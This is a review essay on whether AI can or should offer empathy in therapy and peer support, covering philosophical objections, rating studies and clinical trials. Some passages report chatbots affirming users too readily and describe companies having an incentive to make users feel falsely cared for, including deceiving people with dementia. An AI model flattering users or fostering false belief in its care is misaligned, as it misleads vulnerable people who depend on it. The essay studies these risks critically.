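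The comparison with psychopaths is partly misleading, because a psychopath manipulates people for his own ends and a chatbot has no obvious ends of its own. But the company behind the chatbot does, and if it earns more the longer people talk to the chatbot, it has a reason to make them feel cared for whether or not the conversation helps them. Inzlicht and colleagues, who defend empathic AI, list this among its risks.

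Deception is clearest when a person with dementia believes that a robot really cares about them. The belief may make them less lonely, but Montemayor and colleagues think the deception violates the respect we owe to people. They would prefer supervised visits with real pets, or AI that helps people connect with one another.

Defenders of AI empathy agree that it should not be used secretly, which Inzlicht and colleagues call "dishonest and manipulative". The disagreement is about people who know they are talking to software. Inzlicht and colleagues compare them to viewers who become attached to a television character. Nobody has deceived these viewers, and their feelings are real. The analogy works well for someone who chats to an AI companion for enjoyment, but less well for someone in distress, who may come to rely on the companion in a way that nobody relies on a television character.

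Telling people that they are talking to AI also doesn't make everything it says true. Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, quote the mental health chatbot Woebot, which told a user "we can get through this together". They observe that Woebot is no more "together" with its user than an umbrella is with its owner in the rain. Developers could avoid much of this problem with more careful wording, such as "Many people find this exercise helpful", which encourages users without claiming to share their struggle.

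Montemayor and colleagues think it may be ethical to offer people a "smart journal" that gives feedback on their emotions, if they understand what they are using. It might show a woman that she has written about her brother four times this week, always after a bad night's sleep. She might learn something from this without thinking that the journal was worried about her. But Montemayor and colleagues object to calling this empathy, even if everyone knows it comes from AI. Health services are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and labelling a program "empathic" would make it easier to cut those hours. They fear that people who are suffering would eventually stop expecting a human to respond.

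Changing the label would do little to prevent this, since a hospital could still cut nursing hours and call the replacement a smart journal. The fear also applies whatever the AI is called. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* (2025) predicts that AI will stop people from seeking and giving empathy. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend may offer unwelcome advice instead, whereas AI is always available and consistently kind. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that people who get used to AI's tireless empathy will find ordinary friends disappointing, and that people who let AI express concern on their behalf will get worse at it, just as drivers who always use satellite navigation may forget how to find their way.

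These forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Someone who has practised describing his grief to a chatbot may find it easier to tell his sister about it. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether those who confide in AI ask less of their friends and doctors, and whether they give less in return.

### Why empathy that costs nothing may mean less

Another argument, made by the psychologist Anat Perry in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), is that AI "entails no emotional or time cost" and so can't show that "the recipient holds any unique importance" (quoted critically in Tagesson and Stenseke, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, 2024). When a friend leaves a party to take your call, you learn that you matter more to her than the party. A chatbot gives up nothing to answer you, and would have answered anyone else just as warmly.

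Rubin and colleagues, who include Perry, apply this to therapy. People have limited time and emotional energy, and often avoid empathising without a particular reason, so a therapist's empathy is a sign that she has committed some of these resources to the client. They don't conclude that every client needs a therapist's empathy. Clients vary in how much they want practical tools and human connection, and AI might serve someone who mainly wants exercises for panic attacks. But clients can be wrong about what they need, and some may only learn to use the tools with the help of a therapist who cares about them.

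The argument fits friendship better than therapy. A therapist is paid for her time and will see whoever has the next appointment, so a client can't infer much from her listening, only from what she does beyond her job. A volunteer on TalkLife is unpaid and free to scroll past, so even an unskilled reply shows that someone thought the post worth answering.

Perry's more recent work extends the argument to messages that people write with AI's help. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy leads us to revise our expectations about how close another person is to us and what they will do for us. A friend who writes you a long, thoughtful message today will probably also help you move house next month. The message is weaker evidence of this if AI wrote it, or even edited it. In a talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports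 that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in experiments that varied how much effort a storyteller and a responder had made.

This is a problem for AI assistance as well as replacement, because accepting a suggested sentence with one click takes less effort than spending ten minutes finding the words. But a supporter on TalkLife may have little future contact with the support seeker, so the seeker loses less than a friend would if the message is a poor guide to the supporter's future behaviour, as long as the supporter has at least read the post. Perry's experiments also concern how people judge a response, and don't show that people recover more slowly when the response took less effort.

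One of Tagesson and Stenseke's objections to Perry is that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doesn't believe in it, just as therapy can be good for people who distrust psychologists. This is true, but it doesn't help the case for AI empathy very much. The parent's empathy has value when the child doubts it because the parent really does care, and Perry disputes that AI does.

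They also point out that attitudes can change. In one experiment, researchers told people that an AI had caring motives, was manipulative, or had no motives. Those told that it had caring motives found it more empathic than the others did. This shows that perceived empathy depends on expectations, but the claim that the AI had caring motives was, as far as anyone knows, false. A service that made the same claim would face the objection that it deceives its users.

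One interesting suggestion is personalised AI that treats one person as more important than anyone else and becomes more attached as the relationship deepens. This would address the complaint that a chatbot responds to everyone alike. However, a company could run a million copies, each devoted to a different customer, and no customer would have been chosen over another. Developers could also artificially limit the AI's time, but people might reasonably resent waiting for something that could have answered at once.

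Perry and Inzlicht have since worked together on a review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), which concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI's words as more empathic. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, some would even wait days or weeks for a person's reply. The preference was especially strong for responses that expressed shared feeling or care, as one would expect if people value empathy for the effort it takes.

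### Transference and the repair of ruptures

Psychodynamic therapists have a more specific reason to think the therapist must be a person. They work with transference, the feelings from earlier relationships that clients direct at the therapist. For example, a woman whose mother went cold whenever she needed anything might cancel a session because she is ill, then arrive the following week full of apologies, certain that her therapist is angry. The therapist isn't angry, and asks what she had expected to happen. As they talk, the woman realises that she hides her needs from her husband for the same reason. After several such episodes, she begins to expect people to respond differently.

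The client's part of this could probably happen with AI. Inzlicht and colleagues note that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, think of it as a boyfriend or girlfriend, so people evidently bring strong feelings and expectations to software. AI might also notice that a client apologises whenever she asks for something, and point it out to her. But it may be unable to give her evidence about people. She learns something from her therapist's patience because the therapist could have been annoyed. If a chatbot is patient, she may conclude only that chatbots are patient, and go on hiding her needs from her husband.

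Whether she would draw that conclusion is an empirical question. People sometimes learn from rehearsals and role-play even though they know the other person is acting. The argument also applies much more to some therapies than to others. Grodniewicz and Hohol point out that a psychoanalyst may analyse transference, but a cognitive behavioural therapist is more likely to help clients question their distorted thoughts or face what they fear.

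The argument from rupture covers a wider range of therapies, because a rupture, meaning a strain in the relationship between client and therapist, can happen in any of them. It may show as anger or withdrawal. Suppose a man mentions his dead brother and the therapist gets the brother's name wrong. He doesn't correct her, but he gives short answers for the rest of the hour and says at the end that he may not need to come any more. The therapist asks whether something went wrong, and he says she hasn't been listening. She admits that she got the name wrong, apologizes and asks how it felt to hear it. He stays in therapy and learns that he can complain to someone without losing them.

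A chatbot might never forget a user's brother's name, but it will misunderstand the user in other ways. When the user complains, it can apologise at once, whether or not the complaint is fair, so the apology takes no courage and concedes nothing. The user doesn't have to wonder whether the relationship will survive, and can close the app and start a new conversation at any time. The user would also learn little about how the complaint affects someone else. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite an argument that AI's lack of selfhood rules out a reciprocal relationship with the patient, and report a fear that people who prefer AI's constant positivity may lose the ability to deal with conflict.

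Some of these limits depend on how the AI is designed. Developers could build an AI that notices short answers, asks about them, and keeps disagreeing when the user is mistaken. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that human connection requires "exposure to real-world disagreement and feedback", and in principle AI could provide some disagreement. It still couldn't provide the experience of having hurt somebody and being forgiven. Therapists may be right that this experience changes people, but showing how much it contributes to recovery would require comparing clients who had it with clients who did not.

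Both arguments are much weaker in online peer support. A volunteer who answers a single post has no time to become the object of transference, and a support seeker offended by the reply is more likely to ignore it than to work through the offence with a stranger.

### Could therapy do without a human relationship?

Grodniewicz and Hohol treat the absence of a human therapist as a challenge for AI therapy, not as proof that it is impossible. They point to the shortage of alternatives. Half the world's countries have 13 or fewer mental health workers per 100,000 people, and an estimated 70% of people with a mental illness get no treatment from health care staff. They outline three ways to proceed but do not claim that any will succeed.

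The first strategy, which they call deflation, is to accept that AI therapy has no relationship and make up for the loss elsewhere, for example by delivering techniques more skilfully and consistently than people do. Some techniques already work without a therapist, such as writing about distressing experiences, which reduces distress in at least some groups. This strategy avoids the charge of deception because the AI doesn't need to pretend to care. It resembles the smart journal that Montemayor and colleagues allow, but the hopes for it are higher.

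Another approach is mimicry, which aims to make clients feel that a relationship exists whether or not it does. Grodniewicz and Hohol think chatbot developers usually take this approach. It can be effective, since users of some chatbots report an alliance comparable to the one clients have with human therapists. But the questionnaires behind such results often just replace "therapist" with "app", and may miss how a relationship with software differs. Grodniewicz and Hohol also suspect that mimicry will work worst when clients aren't improving despite their efforts, since feeling "*as if somebody cares*" may not be enough then.

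The most ambitious strategy is emulation, which breaks the therapeutic relationship down into ingredients such as trust, empathy and agreement on goals, and tries to build a real counterpart of each. It is hard to say what would make the empathy real, and if developers reproduce only empathic behaviour, the result is mimicry. However, empathy may matter less than support for the client's autonomy, the sense of having freely chosen one's own goals, which some researchers consider the most important ingredient. AI might be rather good at supporting autonomy, since people may feel less pressure to please a machine than a therapist.

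Minerva and Giubilini agree with the critics that machines can't empathise and that replacing therapists would dehumanise mental health care. But they argue that if patients did better with AI, dehumanisation would be "a cost worth paying", and we would also have to ask whether psychiatry was ever essentially about human connection. They add that AI may not have to be very good to improve on current care, citing an analysis of 365 studies that found psychiatrists only marginally better than chance at predicting suicide attempts.

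The conclusion follows if the outcomes are better, but Minerva and Giubilini call this "a big 'if'" and don't try to establish it. Their example proves less than it seems to, because a therapist's empathy was never mainly a way of making predictions. An algorithm may be better at identifying who is in danger without being any good at persuading that person to stay alive. The conclusion also depends on which outcomes are counted. If patients have fewer symptoms but have stopped confiding in anyone they know, a depression questionnaire will miss that loss.

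Others think AI should stop imitating empathy altogether. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that sharing other people's feelings biases us towards those who resemble us, and that we should instead cultivate "rational compassion", or concern for people's welfare without sharing their pain. *Computer says "No"* (2022) suggests that if Bloom is right, conversational AI should aim at rational compassion too. Bloom also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, which reports that ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups in informal tests. But critics who think AI has no motive to help will say it can't have compassion either, since compassion is a motive to help.

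Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether AI has empathy and ask only how its expressions of empathy affect people. That is a sensible way to study welfare, but the two questions may not be separable. If people feel cared for only when they believe that someone really cares, then how much AI's words help them will depend on what they believe about its inner life. In a comment thread on Inzlicht's newsletter, one of the paper's authors concedes that perhaps the question of whether AI has empathy "should not be sidestepped", because real empathy may be the essence of feeling loved.

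### Which objections better models could meet

Some of these objections point to faults that developers could correct, while others would apply to AI however good it became.

| Objection | Could a better model meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI misreads people or forgets what they said | Yes | Accuracy and memory can improve |
| AI agrees too readily | Probably | Developers can train it to disagree, though some users will like it less |
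| AI can't understand what matters to a patient | Disputed | Understanding may require human experience |
| AI has no motive to help | Disputed | Philosophers disagree about what a motive is |
| AI's attention costs it nothing | No | Greater speed and availability make it cheaper still |
| AI deceives people into feeling cared for | No | A better imitation is more deceptive, though honest design can help |
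| AI lowers what people expect of one another | No | A better substitute gives people less reason to turn to one another |

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a forthcoming paper that draws on Immanuel Kant, argues for a third objection, that AI would misinterpret patients' interests even with full information about them because it has no first-person experience of having interests. For example, a retired teacher may accept more pain so that she is alert when her grandchildren visit. A doctor who has been drowsy at a family lunch knows something about what she would miss on a stronger dose. AI may lack that knowledge and still recommend the right dose. Researchers could test this by comparing how well doctors and AI predict what patients choose, but accurate predictions by AI would not persuade someone who thinks that understanding a choice means knowing what it feels like.

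The full title of *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) answers its own question with "It Depends". An AI that explains a breathing exercise needs little more than accuracy and tact, so most of the objections in the table don't apply to it, but nearly all of them apply to one that offers to be someone's only confidant. Technical progress strengthens the last three objections, because a more convincing chatbot deceives more people and draws more of them away from their friends.

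In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett respond to these problems by proposing that AI help people become more empathic, for instance by playing a patient in a training exercise. They regard AI's own empathy as fake, and think that using it in place of people turns empathy into a commodity that technology companies sell. But the empathy people developed with AI's help would be real, they argue, just as a five-dollar note is worth five dollars whether its owner earned it or found it in the street. They admit that trainees might learn only to say the right things, or come to rely on AI and practise empathy less. Their defence also fits AI coaching better than AI that helps write messages, which may improve the message without changing the person who sends it.

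## Experiments that rate AI and human replies for empathy

Montemayor and colleagues accept that patients benefit from empathy only if they feel it. How AI's words come across therefore matters even to critics who are sure that AI feels nothing. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, the review *AI-Generated Empathy* covers 23 studies of this. In the most common design, researchers take messages describing situations in which people need support and collect replies from both AI and people. Raters who had no part in the exchange then score the replies.

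Suppose someone writes, "My dog died on Sunday and the house is too quiet." A person might answer, "So sorry. I lost mine last year and it does get easier." A chatbot might write four sentences about how much a dog fills a home. Raters' scores reflect only the wording if they don't know who wrote each reply, but also reflect their opinions of AI if they do. To measure the effect of only the source label, researchers can show all raters AI-written replies and tell half the raters that a person wrote them.

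### Chatbots against doctors and crisis volunteers

The best-known early comparison, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, compared doctors' answers to strangers' health questions on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Healthcare professionals who did not know the source of the answers rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's as empathetic but only 4.6% of the doctors', according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT's answers were also much longer. The Lown Institute's *Could AI really replace human doctors?* points out that the doctors didn't know the patients' histories and may have been following Reddit's norms, which don't emphasize empathy.

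Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, chose human repliers who were more likely to do well. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of experiences, five happy and five painful, and ran four experiments with 556 raters in all. GPT-4 produced five replies to each account. For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online wrote compassionate replies, and the researchers kept only those by the five people whom a panel of students and research assistants ranked highest. For the other two, the human replies came from five Toronto helpline volunteers trained to take calls from people in crisis.

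Each rater read one human and one AI reply to every account (or to six of the ten in the last experiment). They scored how well each reply reflected the writer's emotions and how compassionate and how impersonal it was, then chose the better of the two. The table shows how many points higher AI's average compassion score was than the human average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors named |
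|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected online participants | 54 | 0.58 | Not tested |
| 2 | Selected online participants | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis volunteers | 58 | Not tested | 0.50 |

Raters scored AI's replies higher than human replies in every experiment. The difference in the first experiment was 0.73 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call medium to large. Telling raters who wrote each reply cut AI's lead by more than half in the second and third experiments but did not remove it. When choosing between replies from AI and a crisis volunteer, raters preferred AI's 74% of the time when they didn't know who wrote each reply and 62% of the time when they did.

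AI's lead was larger for painful accounts than for happy ones (0.85 against 0.32 points in the first experiment), and people usually bring painful experiences to a support service. In the fourth experiment, raters also judged how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. AI led on all three. Its lead was largest on caring, the quality critics say AI lacks, at 1.02 standard deviations compared with 0.51 for understanding. But these raters knew which replies came from AI, so they were presumably describing what the words expressed rather than crediting GPT-4 with concern for anyone.

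It is a little generous to call the crisis volunteers experts, because they train for telephone calls, in which they can use tone of voice, silence and further questions. Here they had to type a single reply to an account that a researcher had made up. A supplementary comparison found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online participants. This seems more likely to be because a single typed reply gives volunteers little chance to use their training than because the training adds nothing to their empathy. There were also only five volunteers, so the result is better evidence about the 50 replies they wrote than about crisis workers in general.

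### The pooled results

Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals in answering real patients' questions. They found 15, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. In the 13 of the 15 studies whose data could be pooled, all of which used ChatGPT, it scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73% of the time.

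The results behind that average vary widely. In one study, dermatologists scored 0.99 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT for empathy, while in another ChatGPT scored 2.08 higher than the staff who answer patients' complaints. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that chance cannot explain 97% of this variation. The pooled figure is good evidence that ChatGPT's written replies often seem more empathic than human ones, but it does not reliably predict what would happen in any particular clinic.

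The studies were also weak. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six and moderate in nine. Fourteen of the 15 used an unvalidated measure of empathy, usually a single question. Howick (2025), who co-wrote the review, writes in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters used "validated assessment tools", but by the review's count only one study did. That study compared ChatGPT with neurologists and found that ChatGPT led by 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest of the pooled results that favoured AI. One study can't establish that better questionnaires would shrink the lead, but it is a reason to run more studies with validated ones.

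Professionals answered their own patients in only two of the 15 studies. In one, dermatologists scored higher than ChatGPT for empathy. In the other, GPT-4 scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than doctors, nurses and other staff in internal medicine. So knowing the patient may help, but it doesn't guarantee a higher score than AI.

*Comparing perceived empathy and intervention strategies* (Yonatan‐Leus and Brukner) is the study closest to psychotherapy. It used 150 questions from a Reddit forum where qualified therapists offer support. GPT-4 led by 0.97 of a standard deviation in empathy ratings, but the raters were a psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist. A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026), reports a lead of 1.02 but adds little, because it pools only four studies and the review covers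 some of the same research, including the 2023 Reddit comparison.

Raters don't always prefer AI replies. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as a new tool for therapists*, asked 54 clinicians to rate replies to five invented messages from patients in online cognitive behavioural therapy, without telling them which replies came from AI. The clinicians gave the AI replies an average of 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the human replies 3.96, and they rated the two similarly for empathy. With only five pairs of replies, it is hard to know whether AI had no clear advantage here because the raters were clinicians or because the human replies were unusually good.

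### Why AI's replies score well

Length may be one reason. Howcroft and colleagues describe two studies in which ChatGPT's longer replies seemed more empathic than its shorter ones. In one, medical students rated answers to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers did not.

Someone who writes three paragraphs has probably given the problem some thought, so length is a reasonable sign of effort in a human reply. A chatbot can write three paragraphs as easily as one, so raters may be giving it credit for effort it didn't make. But a longer reply also has room to acknowledge a feeling, ask about it and suggest something useful. Researchers would have to compare human and AI replies of equal length to find out how much of AI's lead in empathy ratings comes from length alone.

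Another reason may be that AI replies follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. They conclude that language models have learned a template that people like and use it consistently. A rater who sees only one reply can't notice the repetition, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a month might, and the replies might begin to feel routine.

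Howick blames the health service for doctors' lower ratings. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, at least a third of general practitioners report burnout, and protocols force them to behave like machines, so "we shouldn't be surprised when the bot wins". These conditions probably explain some of the gap in the medical studies, but not why AI beat the selected writers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, since those writers' only task was to be compassionate.

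Comparing AI with a rushed doctor is fair if we want to know whether patients would receive warmer messages than they do now. To learn whether AI can express empathy better than people can, we should compare it with people who have time to write. The same reasoning applies to hurried volunteers on TalkLife.

A more serious problem is that the raters were nearly always bystanders. In the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the people who had asked for help never rated the answers. Bystanders can tell whether a reply sounds kind, but not whether it responds to what the writer was hinting at. Suppose a man whose wife has left him writes that she is away and he isn't sleeping. A rater may admire a sympathetic reply about insomnia, but the man would see that it doesn't address his wife's leaving.

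### The penalty for an AI label

Experiments that vary whether a reply is labelled as human or AI have usually avoided this problem by asking participants about their own lives. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person. In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI system supposedly wrote an answer.

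People found the same kind of reply less empathic and less supportive when they thought it came from AI. They also reported fewer positive emotions and more negative ones. The effect persisted across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

The penalty for believing that AI had replied was fairly modest. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the penalty in the original study as 0.34 of a standard deviation for empathy and 0.43 for "positivity resonance", a sense of mutual warmth, trust and uplift. Zhao repeated the study with 272 participants and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found penalties of 0.47 and 0.37. People who thought AI had replied still felt a fair amount of warmth, with positivity resonance averaging 69.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 77.6 among those who thought a person had replied.

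The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Zhao likewise found a clear penalty for emotional and motivational empathy but not for cognitive empathy, where the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People seem more willing to believe that AI has understood them than that it feels for them or wants to help. Rubin's earlier paper on therapy drew a similar distinction on theoretical grounds.

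The penalty for labelling a reply as AI-written can't simply be subtracted from the advantage of AI's wording, because most of the evidence on wording comes from bystanders, while the evidence on labels comes from recipients. A team at the University of Southern California tested wording and labels together. According to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, participants received a reply written by AI or an untrained person, along with a true or false statement of who wrote it. Both the real author and the stated author affected whether people felt heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which AI's replies generally did better, but when everyone knew the true author, people felt equally heard by AI and by a human.

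Accurate labels can also lead people to rate AI text below human text. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports an experiment with therapy transcripts in which human text overtook AI text on empathy, factual correctness and professionalism once participants knew the sources. A statement is no less accurate because a machine wrote it, so part of the drop in AI's ratings appears to come from a general distrust of AI rather than a judgement about whether it cares. That distrust can be reasonable, since a reader who can't check a claim has good reason to consider its source.

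When raters were told truthfully whether a reply came from AI or a person, AI replies have been rated higher than human ones, about the same, and lower. This may depend partly on who is judging. The bystanders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments could admire an AI reply as a piece of writing, but someone who has just described her own divorce may care more about whether a person read what she wrote.

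Some participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies suspected, without being told, that AI had helped the supposed human author write the reply, and they found it less empathic and less supportive. Their suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or a reply that felt canned may have made them suspicious. Zhao found no reliable link between suspicion and ratings, but had far fewer participants. If suspicion does lower ratings, a volunteer who uses AI to improve their wording could lose some of the benefit, even on a service where a person approves every message.

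All these experiments measured people's reactions to brief exchanges. A label might matter less as someone gets used to a chatbot, or more as they come to depend on it. A Swedish trial has since varied the label during treatment, which lets researchers follow symptoms as well as ratings.

### Whole sessions instead of single replies

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could conduct a full session of cognitive behavioural therapy rather than just answer one message well. They recruited 65 students with mild or moderate problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Each student typed to the chatbot for 30 minutes, and they exchanged 49 messages on average. A second AI model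 tracked the conversation and the time, and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to working out the problem, trying a technique and finishing politely.

Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers use to assess human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, about 0.3 standard deviations below the average of 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies.

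The comparison is less clear than those averages suggest. The chatbot trailed the six high-quality human studies by only 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance, and led five medium-quality ones by 0.52. The human lead must therefore come mainly from the weakest studies, where the therapists' scores are least reliable.

The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, including empathy, validation and collaboration. It did worse on skills specific to this kind of therapy, such as identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients to their own insights and adapting techniques to the person. For example, if a student dreads presentations, the chatbot may acknowledge her fear warmly and then suggest a breathing exercise, whereas a good therapist would have found out that she believes one mistake will prove she doesn't belong at university.

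This is better evidence than ratings of single replies, because people with real problems were responding to what the chatbot said. But the raters knew they were assessing AI, and they had to judge text using a scale designed for recordings of speech. The human therapists came from other studies and may have had harder clients. Herbener also told Dolan that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for their tendency to affirm users too much. A chatbot that agrees with everything might score well for warmth while failing to challenge the belief that keeps the client anxious.

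Other studies of sessions also found that AI has trouble exploring a person's problem. Psychiatric News (2025) reports a comparison of a human therapist with ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. 36% of reviewers thought the human understood the patient's inner reality, and 19% thought ChatGPT did. ChatGPT more often failed to ask enough questions, and some reviewers found its empathy generic. But 7% thought the human therapist missed what the patient needed by sticking too rigidly to the agenda.

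The results differ when the human isn't a professional. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared peer counsellors on a text-based service with a language model instructed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. Three licensed psychologists evaluated the sessions. The peers drifted from the therapy more than the model did. However, the researchers produced the model's sessions by giving it what patients had said to the human counsellors, so the patients could not react to the model. Drifting may also not be a fault in a peer supporter, since someone who wants company may prefer a conversation that doesn't follow a protocol.

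### Which objections the ratings weaken

The ratings are strong evidence that AI can write words that people find caring. They also weaken Montemayor and colleagues' argument that even imitating empathy requires a motive to help, because software with no obvious motive often identifies what matters in a short message well enough to impress readers. The psychiatrists who called empathic care "extremely unlikely" for AI were probably wrong if they had written messages in mind.

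The label experiments support Perry's claim that people value empathy partly for its source, although the modest penalty for an AI label suggests that the words matter too. The ratings don't test her deeper point, that a chatbot gives up nothing by attending to someone, or the objections about motive and deception. Deception becomes easier when people mistake a chatbot's reply for a caring human's. The arguments about transference and rupture concern relationships that develop over months, which none of these experiments observed.

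Researchers also don't yet know whether people recover. Howcroft and colleagues infer that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, but Howick acknowledges that none of the studies they reviewed measured harm. Raters can even give the wrong reply a high score. Someone who saw only one exchange would probably approve of a warm message assuring the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder that he had locked his door.

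## Clinical trials of AI in the therapist's role

Clinical trials can show whether people recover, which ratings of replies can't. Researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or an alternative, then compare their symptoms weeks later. The meaning of a good result depends on the alternative. A chatbot that does better than a waiting list is better than no treatment over those few weeks, but it could still be much worse than a therapist.

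### Against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States ran the first trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, which composes its own replies instead of picking them from a script. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The 210 adults recruited through online advertisements had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent, hard-to-control worry) or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to the chatbot, Therabot, while the other 104 waited for access. Therabot users could keep talking to it for another four weeks, but it no longer prompted them.

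After eight weeks, Therabot users' symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. Among those at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages include some improvement that would have happened without Therabot, because people tend to volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad. But Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than the waiting-list control group for all three conditions.

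Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show why it helped. Its users may have benefited from its techniques, receiving attention, expecting to improve or just writing about their problems. People on a waiting list may also put off helping themselves because they know help is coming, which could make any treatment look better.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial did not assign anyone to a therapist, so he was comparing Therabot users with patients in other studies, who may have been sicker or less keen on apps. The waiting list was a more realistic alternative than a therapist for many participants, since almost three quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment.

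Therabot also had close supervision. If it detected suicidal thoughts, it offered users a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored every message, which one researcher can do for 106 people but not for a million. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

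*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a less encouraging result from a trial in London, which offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, because it randomised only 76 patients and lost track of 30. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part. This may mean that many people waiting for therapy do not want a chatbot in the meantime.

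### Against an ordinary chatbot

If a chatbot helps people through its therapeutic techniques, one designed for therapy should help more than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this with 147 adults over three weeks in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. One group used ChatMind, an app that guides people towards small steps to improve their situation. Another group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires.

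Depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than in the third group, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. ChatMind, the therapy app, did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users. But this was a pilot study, too small to detect a modest advantage for either chatbot. The benefit of both is also uncertain, since neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

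### Against group therapy

The largest of these trials, reported in Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, remembers earlier conversations and combines open-ended support with exercises from several kinds of therapy.

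The table shows how the Kai group's results differed from those of the other two groups. Anxiety scores range from 0 to 21 and depression scores from 0 to 27.

| Outcome | Kai compared with group therapy | Kai compared with waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.17 points lower | 2.15 points lower |
| Depression | No significant difference after correction | 1.99 points lower |
| Post-traumatic stress | No difference | No difference |
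| Well-being | 5.72 points higher | 9.16 points higher |

The two anxiety figures are almost identical, which suggests that group therapy did nothing for anxiety. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which appears to cover the same trial, gives the underlying scores. Average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai, but rose from 7.47 to 8.65 with group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from other students getting worse during a stressful period in Israel. Kai may have protected its users from that stress, which would be valuable, but their average anxiety fell by less than one point.

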